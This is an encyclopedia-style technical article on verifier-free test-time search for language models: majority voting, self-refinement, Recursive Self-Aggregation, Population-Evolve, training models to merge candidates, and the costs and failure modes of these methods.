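# Verifier-free test-time search: how language models generate, critique and select among many solutions without a ground-truth checker

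## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Verifier-free test-time search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model without further training. The model generates many solutions to the same problem, and a procedure selects one or merges them into one without using a checking program, hidden tests or an answer key. The procedure therefore has to rely on evidence from the models: how often the solutions agree, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or its assessment when prompted to judge or criticise the solutions. These methods belong to the wider field of test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation when using a model rather than when training it.

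Here, a verifier is anything outside the generating model that indicates whether, or how far, a solution is correct. An exact verifier never errs, but such verifiers are scarce. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists code with a test suite, formal proofs that a proof assistant can read, and numerical problems with an answer key as tasks that have checkers, but notes that even these checkers often score a proxy for correctness, such as a finite set of tests that an incorrect program can still pass.

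### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text it has written so far. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. This step often repeats thousands of times. Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so a small early difference can lead two runs on the same question to different answers. For example, one run might start a geometry solution by setting up coordinates, while another looks for similar triangles.

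A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1 have probabilities of about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so repeated runs give much the same text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range when the final answer is chosen by vote. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also lists rewording the prompt and using several models as ways to vary the answers.

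A candidate is one complete attempt at a problem, usually with its reasoning. A population is the set of candidates that a method holds at one time for one problem.

### What N attempts are worth

Pass@1 is the probability that a single candidate is correct, and pass@N is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. Coverage is a looser term for the same idea as pass@N. Over a benchmark, it is the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct.

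Suppose a model gets a particular problem right 30% of the time. If it generates 16 independent candidates, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.7^16, or about 0.3%, so the chance that at least one is right (pass@16) is about 99.7%. On average, nearly five of the 16 are right. But the user needs one answer, and a candidate picked at random is still right only 30% of the time. The difference between pass@N and the accuracy of the chosen answer is the selection gap, which here is almost 70 percentage points. Pass@N is the highest accuracy a method can reach if it only selects among the candidates.

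The formula behind the example, 1 − (1 − p)^N, holds for one problem with a fixed success rate p, but it can overstate coverage when p is a benchmark average. A model that scores 30% on a benchmark might solve 30% of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case pass@16 is still 30%. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that the formula gives only an upper bound on coverage when problems differ in difficulty. Under one common model, in which difficulty follows a Beta distribution, the share of unsolved problems falls like N^(−α), where a small α means many problems that the model almost never solves. With α = 0.5, halving the share of unsolved problems takes four times as many samples.

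For measuring pass@N, most researchers use an estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. Generate n candidates, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets that contain only wrong candidates. With 16 candidates of which 5 are correct, pass@4 comes to 1 − 330/1820, or about 82%. Plugging the observed rate of 5/16 into the simpler formula gives 78%, and the paper shows that this shortcut comes out too low consistently. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds a warning about what the estimator assumes: the n candidates must be independent draws for the same prompt, and it stops meaning anything if someone feeds it the test cases of a single submission as though they were attempts.

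*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it, using up to 10,000 sampled solutions per problem from models that are now old. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When voting or a trained scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

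High coverage can overstate a model's ability. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every text a non-zero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, so coverage is informative only at a practical number of samples. A short numerical answer can also be right by luck or after bad reasoning. And sampling doesn't always help. Every model in the small Pythia family scored zero on a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

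A good selector could improve the scores of today's strongest models too. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) cites leaderboard figures from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks. From pass@1 to pass@5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gains 20.9, which is how much each would gain from perfect selection among five attempts. In the paper's own experiments, on much smaller open models, the selection gap grew as N grew.

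### Three early ways to get from many answers to one

Best-of-N, the most direct method, scores each candidate with a function v and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built the best-known early version in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, trained a second model to judge whether a solution was correct, and at test time kept the solution it ranked highest. The method's accuracy depends on v. It reaches pass@N if v is perfect, but if v is useless, the method picks at random while using N times the compute of a single sample.

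Majority voting, or self-consistency, needs no scorer. It dates from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In the paper's experiments, more chains kept helping, up to the maximum tested of 40 per question. According to the Guide, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K with one chain and 74.4% with 40. A hybrid called weighted voting adds up the scores of candidates that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

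Self-refinement spends the extra computation in sequence. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes a solution, writes feedback on it, and revises it using the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. It repeats the last two steps until a stopping condition is met. There is only ever one current candidate, so the method needs no selection step but can't compare alternatives. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* that such loops work well when the feedback comes from a reliable outside source. When the model has only its own criticism, the studies they collect mostly find little or no gain on reasoning and planning tasks, and sometimes a loss, because revisions also turn right answers into wrong ones. Most of those studies date from 2023. Newer reasoning models do a good deal of checking and backtracking inside a single long attempt,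 so the old results don't carry over directly.

### When the most common answer is right

Voting relies on the intuition, described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), that several different lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. If that is so, the correct answer can win without a majority.

Whether voting helps the earlier model, which is right 30% of the time, depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. If they are spread over ten values at 7% each, then in 16 samples the correct answer appears about five times and each wrong one about once, so the vote will usually find the correct answer. But if 40% of the samples share the same wrong answer, that answer gets about six votes to the correct answer's five. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the vote is right falls from the 30% of a single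 sample toward zero.

As the number of samples N grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, called the mode, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy over a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems whose mode is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. On every problem with a wrong mode, a large vote does worse than a single sample. Steady improvement with N, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists as a property of voting, therefore can't hold in general.

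Bay and Yearick compared voting with coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, in a released set of attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at 500 MATH problems with 256 attempts each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 samples and then levelled off, while coverage rose to 88%. The model solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time, so more than half of voting's correct answers came from problems where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers varied enough for the correct one to win. This is a good result for a method that takes little compute, but for over 40% of the problems the model produced a correct answer that voting did not select.

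Voting works only if different candidates can give the same answer. It needs a function that extracts an answer from each candidate and decides whether two answers are equivalent. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but no two essays of any length are identical, two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence, and two correct programs can differ on every line. If no two answers match, each candidate gets one vote and the method picks one at random.

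Some methods don't require answers to match exactly. Xia and colleagues describe a variant that gives a model all the candidates and asks which is most consistent with the rest, though long candidates soon fill the model's context window. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) instead clusters vectors that represent each response's meaning and returns a representative of the largest cluster. On open-ended text, neither this method nor the simpler selectors tested alongside it did better than taking one sample. The paper attributes this to the responses varying too little for any choice among them to matter. Even with more variety, a large cluster of proofs would only show that the model tends to use a certain approach, and the proofs in it may well all have the same gap.

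For programs, a better option is to run all the candidate programs on the same inputs and vote on the outputs. This brings in a little information from outside the model, since somebody has to supply the inputs and a computer has to execute the code.

### The loop that a scorer makes possible

With a program that can score any candidate, search can build on the best candidates instead of only choosing among them. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that takes a program and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The system keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each cycle, it prompts a language model with a parent program, a few other programs from the database and their results, and asks for a change to the parent. It then runs, scores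 and stores the changed program, and the better programs are used in later cycles. One run found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which had stood for 56 years. Nonsensical proposals don't derail the search, because they score badly and aren't developed further. However, the need for automatic scoring rules out tasks whose evaluation requires manual experiments. This limit still applies to the commercial version, for which *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists a seed program and an evaluator as the two things every customer must provide.

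*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mind Evolution, which applied this kind of population search, previously used for code, to travel and meeting plans written in ordinary language. A program still parsed every plan and scored it against the constraints.

### Select, then recombine

These methods look unrelated until one writes them in the same form, which Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *Squeeze Evolve*, do. Start with a population P(0) of sampled candidates. Each round applies two operations, a selection and then a recombination:

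P(t + 1) = recombine( select( P(t) ) ).

Selection decides which candidates, or groups of candidates, go forward. Recombination turns them into new candidates, usually by showing them to a model and asking for something better. A fitness signal, which estimates how good each candidate is, guides both steps. The signal may be an explicit number or implicit in what the model keeps when it rewrites. The table follows their classification. Its third row is Recursive Self-Aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges small random groups of candidates into new ones.

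| Method | Rounds | Population | Selection | Recombination | Fitness signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 | N | Largest group of matching answers | None | Frequency of the answer |
| Self-refinement | Several | 1 | The model's critique of its own candidate | Rewrite in the light of the critique | The critique, in words |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | Several | N | Random groups of K candidates | Model writes one candidate from each group | Implicit |
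| AlphaEvolve | Many | Varies | Preference for high scores | Model writes a new program from earlier ones | External evaluator |

Their table doesn't include best-of-N, which would sit next to voting but uses a score instead of a count. The methods also overlap. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* that their method is the same as self-refinement when each group has one candidate.

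The most important difference between the methods is whether they recombine candidates, as shown in the recombination column. Voting and best-of-N return one of the original candidates, or its answer, so their accuracy cannot exceed the pass@N of the first population. The other methods aggregate or rewrite candidates to produce new text. Venkatraman and colleagues observe that an attempt with a wrong final answer may contain correct intermediate steps, and that a model given several such attempts may combine those steps. These methods can therefore, in principle, exceed the first population's pass@N. But each round replaces the population, so a candidate that the model fails to identify as correct can disappear, along with whatever was distinctive about it. Researchers call it diversity collapse when a population narrows over the rounds to a few similar candidates.

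### How much a signal brings in from outside

The last row of the table differs from the rest in the source of its fitness signal. One can roughly order such signals by how much information they carry that the generating model did not already have.

Agreement between answers and token probabilities are both by-products of generation, so neither directly measures whether an answer is right. A high probability for every token in a solution means that each token was predictable from the text before it, which is related to being right but isn't the same thing. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. A random pick among the model's candidate solutions was right 65.7% of the time, and picking by a standard confidence measure lowered that to 61.9%. Confidence can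 still help when used more carefully, as the paper's own rule, which takes account of low confidence early in the reasoning, reached 69.7%.

In self-verification, a model scores or compares its own candidate answers. This adds no new facts, but judging is a different task from solving, and a model may spot an error in a finished solution that it was prone to make while writing. *FineVerify* (2026) tests this on questions that require searching the web. On one benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, GPT-5-mini had a pass@1 of 45.0%, but when the pool contained a correct answer, the method picked one 80.3% of the time. Comparing these two figures somewhat overstates the benefit of self-verification, because the second leaves out pools with no correct answer. That exclusion raises any selector's score, and even a random pick from the remaining pools would be right more than 45.0% of the time.

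Training on labeled solutions to other problems gives a judge information about what correct work looks like, but not about the answer to the current problem. According to *Inference Scaling Laws*, weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting if the judge gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Xia and colleagues mention that such judges are biased toward length and formatting.

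Partial checks test candidates against the problem itself. The weakest form runs candidate programs on test inputs without knowing the right outputs. Public tests, the worked examples printed with a contest problem, also supply a few right outputs. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) experiments with checkers of increasing strength: one that accepts everything, artificial ones that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, the public tests, the private tests, and both sets of tests together. Partial checks can pass wrong programs, and Xia and colleagues report an argument that these false passes cap accuracy however many samples are drawn.

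The most reliable way to select an answer is with an exact checker. The clearest example is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof. With an exact checker, any gain in coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, becomes a gain in accuracy. Benchmarks often treat a full test suite as if it were exact. Brown and colleagues did so on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250.

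The order is not strict. When a model writes its own tests, the code is actually run, but the expected outputs may be wrong, and it is hard to say in advance whether these tests select better than a good judge. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) directly compares natural-language selection, generated tests, public tests and symbolic equivalence, on the grounds that researchers usually evaluate them separately.

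### What counts as verifier-free

Researchers draw the line between verifier-free and verifier-based methods at different points on this scale. Maheswaran and colleagues call a method verifier-free when its fitness signal comes entirely from the models' own outputs. Because they write "models", one model's confidence in another's text also qualifies. Venkatraman and colleagues let a model judge its own candidates but class it as an external verifier if it has been fine-tuned for judging. Brown and colleagues distinguish reward models from automatic verifiers and group reward models with voting, as methods to use when no automatic verifier exists. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses "verifier-free" to mean training a small model on reasoning that a larger one wrote, and it counts even a prompt that asks a model to judge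 as a verifier. Two papers with "verifier-free" in their titles may therefore not be comparable.

From here on, a search is verifier-free if neither the search nor the final choice uses a ground-truth checker, hidden test or answer key. Experimenters may still grade the chosen answer with a key afterwards to report accuracy. A language model may judge the candidates, whether or not it wrote them. Trained judges and public tests are borderline cases. They are not hidden tests or answer keys, but trained judges have learned from labelled answers and public tests contain a few correct outputs, so any result that relies on either needs that stated next to it.

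## Recursive Self-Aggregation: merging candidates over many rounds

In Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), one model generates a population of candidates, then repeatedly reads them in small random groups and writes a new candidate from each group. It uses no scores, critiques or rankings. Venkatraman and colleagues introduced RSA in September 2025, and several later papers on verifier-free search use it as their baseline.

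### The algorithm

Three numbers set the size of a run: the population size N, the group size K and the number of rounds T.

1. The model samples N candidates, each from the problem alone.
2. The procedure draws N groups. Each group holds K different candidates picked at random from the population, so a candidate can land in several groups or in none.
3. For each group, the model receives the problem and the K candidates, with a prompt that asks for one improved solution. The N new solutions replace the old population.
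4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until round T. The procedure then returns either a random candidate from the last population or its most common answer.

Venkatraman and colleagues mostly used N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, and they always picked the final answer at random from the last population. Their scores therefore measure the quality of that population, without any gain from voting.

The Recursive Self-Aggregation paper prints one merge in full. The problem asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Since 9! = 2^7 × 3^4 × 5 × 7, such a divisor can't be a multiple of 2 or 5, which leaves products of 3s and at most one 7. All four candidates had ruled out multiples of 5, but only one had also correctly ruled out even numbers. The merged solution used that shortcut, took a factorisation formula from a different candidate, and checked the ten remaining divisors in a table that none of the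 candidates contained. Its answer was 1 + 21 + 81 = 103.

### How a correct answer spreads

Suppose two of the 16 candidates are correct. There are 1,820 ways to choose four candidates out of 16, and 1,001 of them use only the 14 wrong ones. A random group therefore has a 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%, chance of containing at least one correct candidate. On average, the model has a correct solution to work from in about seven of the 16 groups.

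If the model always recognised a correct solution, the next population would have about seven correct ones. Only 7% of its groups would then lack a correct candidate, and one round later about 15 of the 16 candidates would be correct.

Real models recognise correct solutions less reliably. Farmanfarmaian (2026) measured this for a single merge in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, using groups of four candidates with a known number of correct ones and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model that Venkatraman and colleagues also used. The merged answer was right 67.2% of the time when exactly one candidate was correct, and 88.7% when two or more were. In the example, 40% of the groups contain one correct candidate and 5% contain both. At those rates, about five of the next 16 candidates would be correct, up from two, even if no all-wrong group produced a right answer. This estimate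 is probably optimistic, because a problem that the model solves in two of 16 attempts is harder than the average problem behind those rates.

The same arithmetic gives a rough condition for an answer to spread. Each of the N groups includes a given candidate with probability K/N, so a candidate appears in K groups on average. If the model keeps that candidate's answer with probability r each time, the answer has about K × r copies in the next round, as long as it is still rare. With K = 4, the answer spreads if the model keeps it more than a quarter of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer that the model keeps just as often spreads just as fast.

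### Results with a small model

Venkatraman and colleagues compared RSA with other methods that need no training and no outside checker. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as per cent accuracy. AIME-25 and HMMT-25 each contain 30 competition mathematics problems from 2025. The two Reasoning Gym sets each contain 100 computer-generated puzzles, and SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge.

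| Method | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 | LiveCodeBench | Reasoning Gym, games | Reasoning Gym, cognition and ARC | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Self-verified sampling | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 56.4 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Self-refinement, 10 steps | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 65.5 | 49.2 | 43.5 |
| Majority voting | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 65.2 | 46.1 | **48.2** |
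| One merge of 4 candidates | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 65.2 | 48.6 | 45.9 |
| RSA | **73.2** | **47.6** | **56.7** | **69.0** | **52.0** | 47.4 |

Voting and self-verified sampling each used 160 candidates per problem, to match RSA's 16 candidates in each of ten rounds. In self-verified sampling, the model judged each candidate separately, and the score is the average accuracy of the candidates it accepted. Voting has no entry for LiveCodeBench because that benchmark's answers are programs.

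RSA beats a single sample on every benchmark, by 29 points on AIME-25. Voting achieves most of that gain, trailing RSA by about one and a half problems out of 30. RSA's lead over voting is larger on HMMT-25, at nearly 13 points, and even self-refinement beats voting there. One would expect this if the model's most common answer to the harder problems is often wrong. On SuperGPQA, voting beats RSA by a little under a point in a single run of 1,000 questions. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which suits voting.

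The comparison with a single merge is less even than the others, because that method read four candidates while RSA generated 160. Venkatraman and colleagues chose four because the model performed worse with longer prompts, and they see a main advantage of RSA in its ability to use many more candidates than fit in one prompt. The experiment therefore shows that ten rounds beat one small merge, but not how much of the gain comes from repetition and how much from the extra candidates.

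RSA also improved the other four open models tested, including ones trained to reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, it raised Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public evaluation set. That was higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost. Google's interface hides the model's full reasoning, so the model was prompted to include a summary of it with each answer, and it used those summaries to merge candidates. The 37.8% is for a single attempt, so the result doesn't show how much voting over as many attempts as RSA used would have gained.

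### Does merging find new answers?

A merged solution can be right because the model picked out a correct candidate, combined good steps from several wrong ones, or ignored them all and solved the problem again. Only combining steps would let RSA reliably find correct solutions when its first population contained none, and accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the three explanations.

Farmanfarmaian's experiment adds the missing control, in which the model answers from the problem alone. The other condition used the same model and settings, but the model read four candidates before answering. The experiment used 472 groups of candidates for problems from AIME-25 and HMMT-25.

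| Correct candidates among the four | Merge | Fresh attempt | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, the model found the right answer 15.5% of the time after reading them, less often than with a fresh attempt, so these recoveries alone are not evidence of recombination. When one candidate was correct, merging did much better than a fresh attempt, but the gain was not statistically significant. When two or more were correct, merging clearly beat a fresh attempt, but the sample was too small to tell whether merging was better or worse than voting, which needs no further generation.

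Wrong candidates seem to pull the model toward their answers. On AIME-25, when the model merged four wrong candidates and got a wrong answer, that answer matched one of the four 84.5% of the time. Wrong answers from fresh attempts, which could match only by coincidence, did so 37.1% of the time. But solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, so part of the harm may come from the long prompt itself.

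The model can combine useful parts of different wrong candidates when a task requires it. On an artificial task whose answer was the sum of two values, each found in a different wrong candidate, merging got 76.7% right and a fresh attempt got none. Recombination seems rare on real competition problems. Maheswaran and colleagues found that merges on AIME 2025 with a Qwen3 model were never right when all four candidates were wrong, and always right when all four were correct. On HMMT 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the figures were 3–9% and 99%.

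The samples are small. Farmanfarmaian's result on all-wrong groups depends on about 20 problems where the two arms differed. The candidates also stopped at their first stated answer, which prevented any later self-correction, and the experiment tested only one merge, while RSA performs many in sequence. Still, the experiment suggests that RSA mostly works by multiplying correct candidates that already exist.

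Venkatraman and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that merging rarely solves problems that the first population missed. If it often did, the population's pass@N would tend to rise, but on the two mathematics sets pass@N stayed roughly level over the rounds while pass@1 climbed toward it. On LiveCodeBench, pass@N fell by 6–8%, which means that on some problems every correct program disappeared during the search. RSA still gained seven points there because correct programs became more common on more problems than they disappeared from.

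So RSA narrows the selection gap. In practice pass@N acts as its ceiling, as it does for voting, but RSA gets closer to it.

### Choosing N, K and T

Venkatraman and colleagues varied each setting with the same 4B model.

More rounds helped almost everywhere. The exception was the Reasoning Gym set on cognition and ARC puzzles, where accuracy declined after the fifth round.

Increasing the group size from one candidate to two, which changes the task from refining a solution to comparing solutions, gave the biggest gain. Returns diminished beyond three on most tasks, and the authors suspect the model can't make good use of very long prompts.

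A larger population starts with a higher pass@N, which raises its ceiling, but it takes longer to approach that ceiling. If one candidate is correct at the start and the number of correct ones doubles each round, filling a population of 16 with correct candidates takes four rounds, and filling one of 128 takes seven. In the paper's tests of N = 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy rose with N at first, then fell slightly at the largest sizes on AIME-25 and the games set. The paper recommends a smaller population when time allows only a few rounds and the prompt has no room for bigger groups.

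They also measured diversity on AIME-25 as the average distance between vectors representing each solution's meaning. Diversity jumped after the first merge and then fell steadily, and it fell further with larger groups and smaller populations. Some of this decline is intended, since little diversity is left when the solutions all reach the right answer.

The population can also settle on a wrong answer. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, looked for attractors, their term for sets of answers that a search rarely leaves once it has entered them. They ran RSA with 12 candidates on three models and three benchmarks of mathematics and games. Depending on the model and benchmark, 61% to 89% of runs had entered an attractor within the first four populations. Among pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors,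 5% to 13% had exactly one run with only wrong answers. In those pairs, the model could reach a right answer, but one run had become stuck on wrong ones. Using several models in the search made early attractors less common.

### Population-Evolve: every rewrite reads everything

*Population-Evolve* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, December 2025) closely resembles RSA but does not use random groups. For each rewrite, the model reads the whole previous population, usually 16 solutions, along with an "evolve prompt". This prompt includes a warning that the solutions may be right or wrong and an instruction to write a detailed new one. To fit 16 solutions into one prompt, the method deletes the model's long private reasoning and keeps only the final write-ups. The run lasts up to 16 rounds and ends with a majority vote.

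In RSA's terms, this sets K equal to N. Each candidate is used in all 16 rewrites instead of about four, so the population should agree sooner, and it typically converged within four to eight rounds. The drawback is that all 16 rewrites start from the same material, so no part of the population can develop separately, even temporarily. Once the candidates agree, the final vote makes little difference.

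On 60 HMMT problems from 2024 and 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 53.2% with one sample, 58.3% with a vote over 64 samples, and 64.2% with Population-Evolve. The pass@16 of independent samples was 76.6%. Averaged over three contest sets and three small models, Population-Evolve beat the 64-sample vote by 5.7 points, but it also used more generations. The first population plus sixteen rounds comes to 272 generations, and stopping after four to eight rounds would still take 80 to 144.

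Zhang and colleagues also compared Population-Evolve with GenSelect, in which the model reads 16 candidates and picks the best one without rewriting any. They repeated that choice 32 times per problem and took a vote over the picks. GenSelect achieved about 40% to 70% of Population-Evolve's gain over voting, depending on the model. On the HMMT problems with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, it scored 63.8%, almost the same as Population-Evolve. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the model compare solutions side by side, and a smaller part from rewriting them over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their method against RSA, so it is unclear whether random groups or the whole population work better with the same compute.

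### Training a model to merge

Developers usually improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. Venkatraman and colleagues found that when both models used RSA, the one trained this way did worse than the untrained one on four of five benchmarks, even though one would expect the training to help.

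They explain this as a mismatch between training and use. Ordinary training presents only bare problems, but in RSA every call after the first round contains a problem plus four long solutions, some of them wrong. Because training never rewarded good behaviour on such prompts, it can make the model worse at merging without any change in the reward.

Their remedy changes the data and leaves the learning algorithm alone. For each training problem x, the original model writes a set S of four candidates. Half of the training prompts contain only x, and the other half contain x and S in the format that RSA uses. In both cases the reward r depends on whether the new solution y reaches the known answer, so training maximises

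E[ r(y) ] with y drawn from p(· | x), and E[ r(y) ] with y drawn from p(· | x, S).

The training set had 16,000 mathematics problems and 2,048 problems from each of six puzzle types. Both versions of the model trained for 300 steps with identical settings. When run with RSA, the version trained to merge beat the ordinarily trained one on all five benchmarks and beat the untrained model on all except AIME-25. It improved a lot on LiveCodeBench although its training contained no programming, which suggests that it learned something general about reading other solutions. Only the prompts differed between the two versions, so the experiment supports the mismatch explanation, but it doesn't show what the ordinarily trained model does wrong when it merges.

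This training needs an answer key, but only for the training problems. At test time, the search is still verifier-free.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in methods like this one. First, the model keeps changing during training, so the practice candidates come from a different model than the one that will eventually write them. Second, nothing rewards the first round for producing candidates that are useful to merge, so they may all be alike. The paper's method, ParaGator, generates fresh candidates from the current model throughout training. It rewards the candidate stage for pass@k, so that one success among several different attempts is enough, and the merging stage for pass@1.

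*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards only the final merged answer. The model writes a pool of candidates, and the procedure draws several groups from it. The model then writes several merged solutions for each group, and the group's score is the share of these that are correct. Each candidate gets credit according to how much better than average its groups scored. A candidate with a wrong answer can therefore earn credit if it contains an idea that helps the merge, and a correct one earns little if it adds nothing to its groups. Starting from the same Qwen3-4B model, this training gave up to 15% higher performance than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in tests that jointly scaled up reasoning length, number of candidates and merging. RSA was one of the methods used to combine the three at test time.

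### The cost

With the standard settings, RSA generates 16 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 160 per problem. The calls within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another.

Maheswaran and colleagues put the total at 500 to 700 times as many tokens as a single answer. They don't break the figure down, but it is probably so far above the 160 solutions the model writes because it also counts the text the model reads. Over nine rounds of merging, the model reads four candidates in each of 144 calls, which adds 576 solutions' worth of text. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the bill grows by less than the token count.

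A merge can also be quicker than a fresh attempt. In Farmanfarmaian's groups where every candidate was wrong, a merge processed about 18,700 input tokens and generated about 1,700 in 14 seconds, while a fresh attempt generated about 8,300 in 56 seconds. Matching RSA and voting by the number of candidates, as Venkatraman and colleagues did, is therefore only a rough way to equalise their compute.

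RSA also uses the same amount of compute on every problem, even those the first population has already solved. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by having a model, the orchestrator, choose each step of the search. The orchestrator does not attempt the problem itself. At each turn, it can request a new solution in a direction it specifies, request a merge of several existing solutions, or propose one as final. After a proposal, another call tries to refute the proposed solution. If that call finds a fault, its corrected solution joins the pool and the search continues.

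Meng and Zhang tested ODSA on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, and gave the other methods about the same budget as ODSA. Gemma 4 31B scored 42.7% with one sample, 44.7% with voting and 60.7% with ODSA. A single merge of many candidates, each shortened to a list of steps, also scored 60.7%. The single merge scored higher than ODSA with GPT-OSS-120B (52.7% to 50.0%) and lower with DeepSeek V4 Flash (69.3% to 75.3%). Meng and Zhang didn't run RSA, but these results are relevant to it because RSA's advantage over a single merge came from a test in which that merge read only four candidates. Shortening the candidates removes part of the reason for that limit.

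### Bad candidates spread too

Increasing the population size N can lower final accuracy, even though a larger population may have a higher ceiling. In November 2026, Buvanesh and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, using populations of 8, 32 and 128 and up to ten rounds. Accuracy improved over the rounds, but final accuracy was 6 points lower with 128 candidates than with 8, while using about 16 times as much compute.

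One problem, which requires a complete Python program in a single reply, shows how this can happen. The model occasionally tried to call a tool to test its code instead, which the benchmark doesn't support, so those replies counted as wrong. With N = 128, they made up 5.8% of the first population. The model imitated them in later merges, even though the prompt still required a program, and by the last round they made up 40%. With N = 8, they stayed rare.

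Part of the difference may come from chance in the initial population. If 5.8% of replies have the fault, a population of eight will have no faulty replies about 62% of the time, so there is nothing for the fault to spread from. A population of 128 will almost certainly contain several. Larger populations are also more likely to include a rare correct solution, so whether size helps depends on whether the model is more likely to copy the rare faults or the rare correct solutions. Buvanesh and colleagues present the tool calls as one cause of the decline, but we can't tell from a single problem how much of the 6 points they explain.

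To remedy this, they had the model score its own candidates each round, several at a time in random groups, and kept only the top half for the next round's merges. On the problem with the tool calls, this cut the faulty replies to almost zero and raised the final accuracy from 40% to 87%. Over the whole benchmark, it reversed the decline, so larger populations now did better, and accuracy per dollar improved even with the cost of scoring included.

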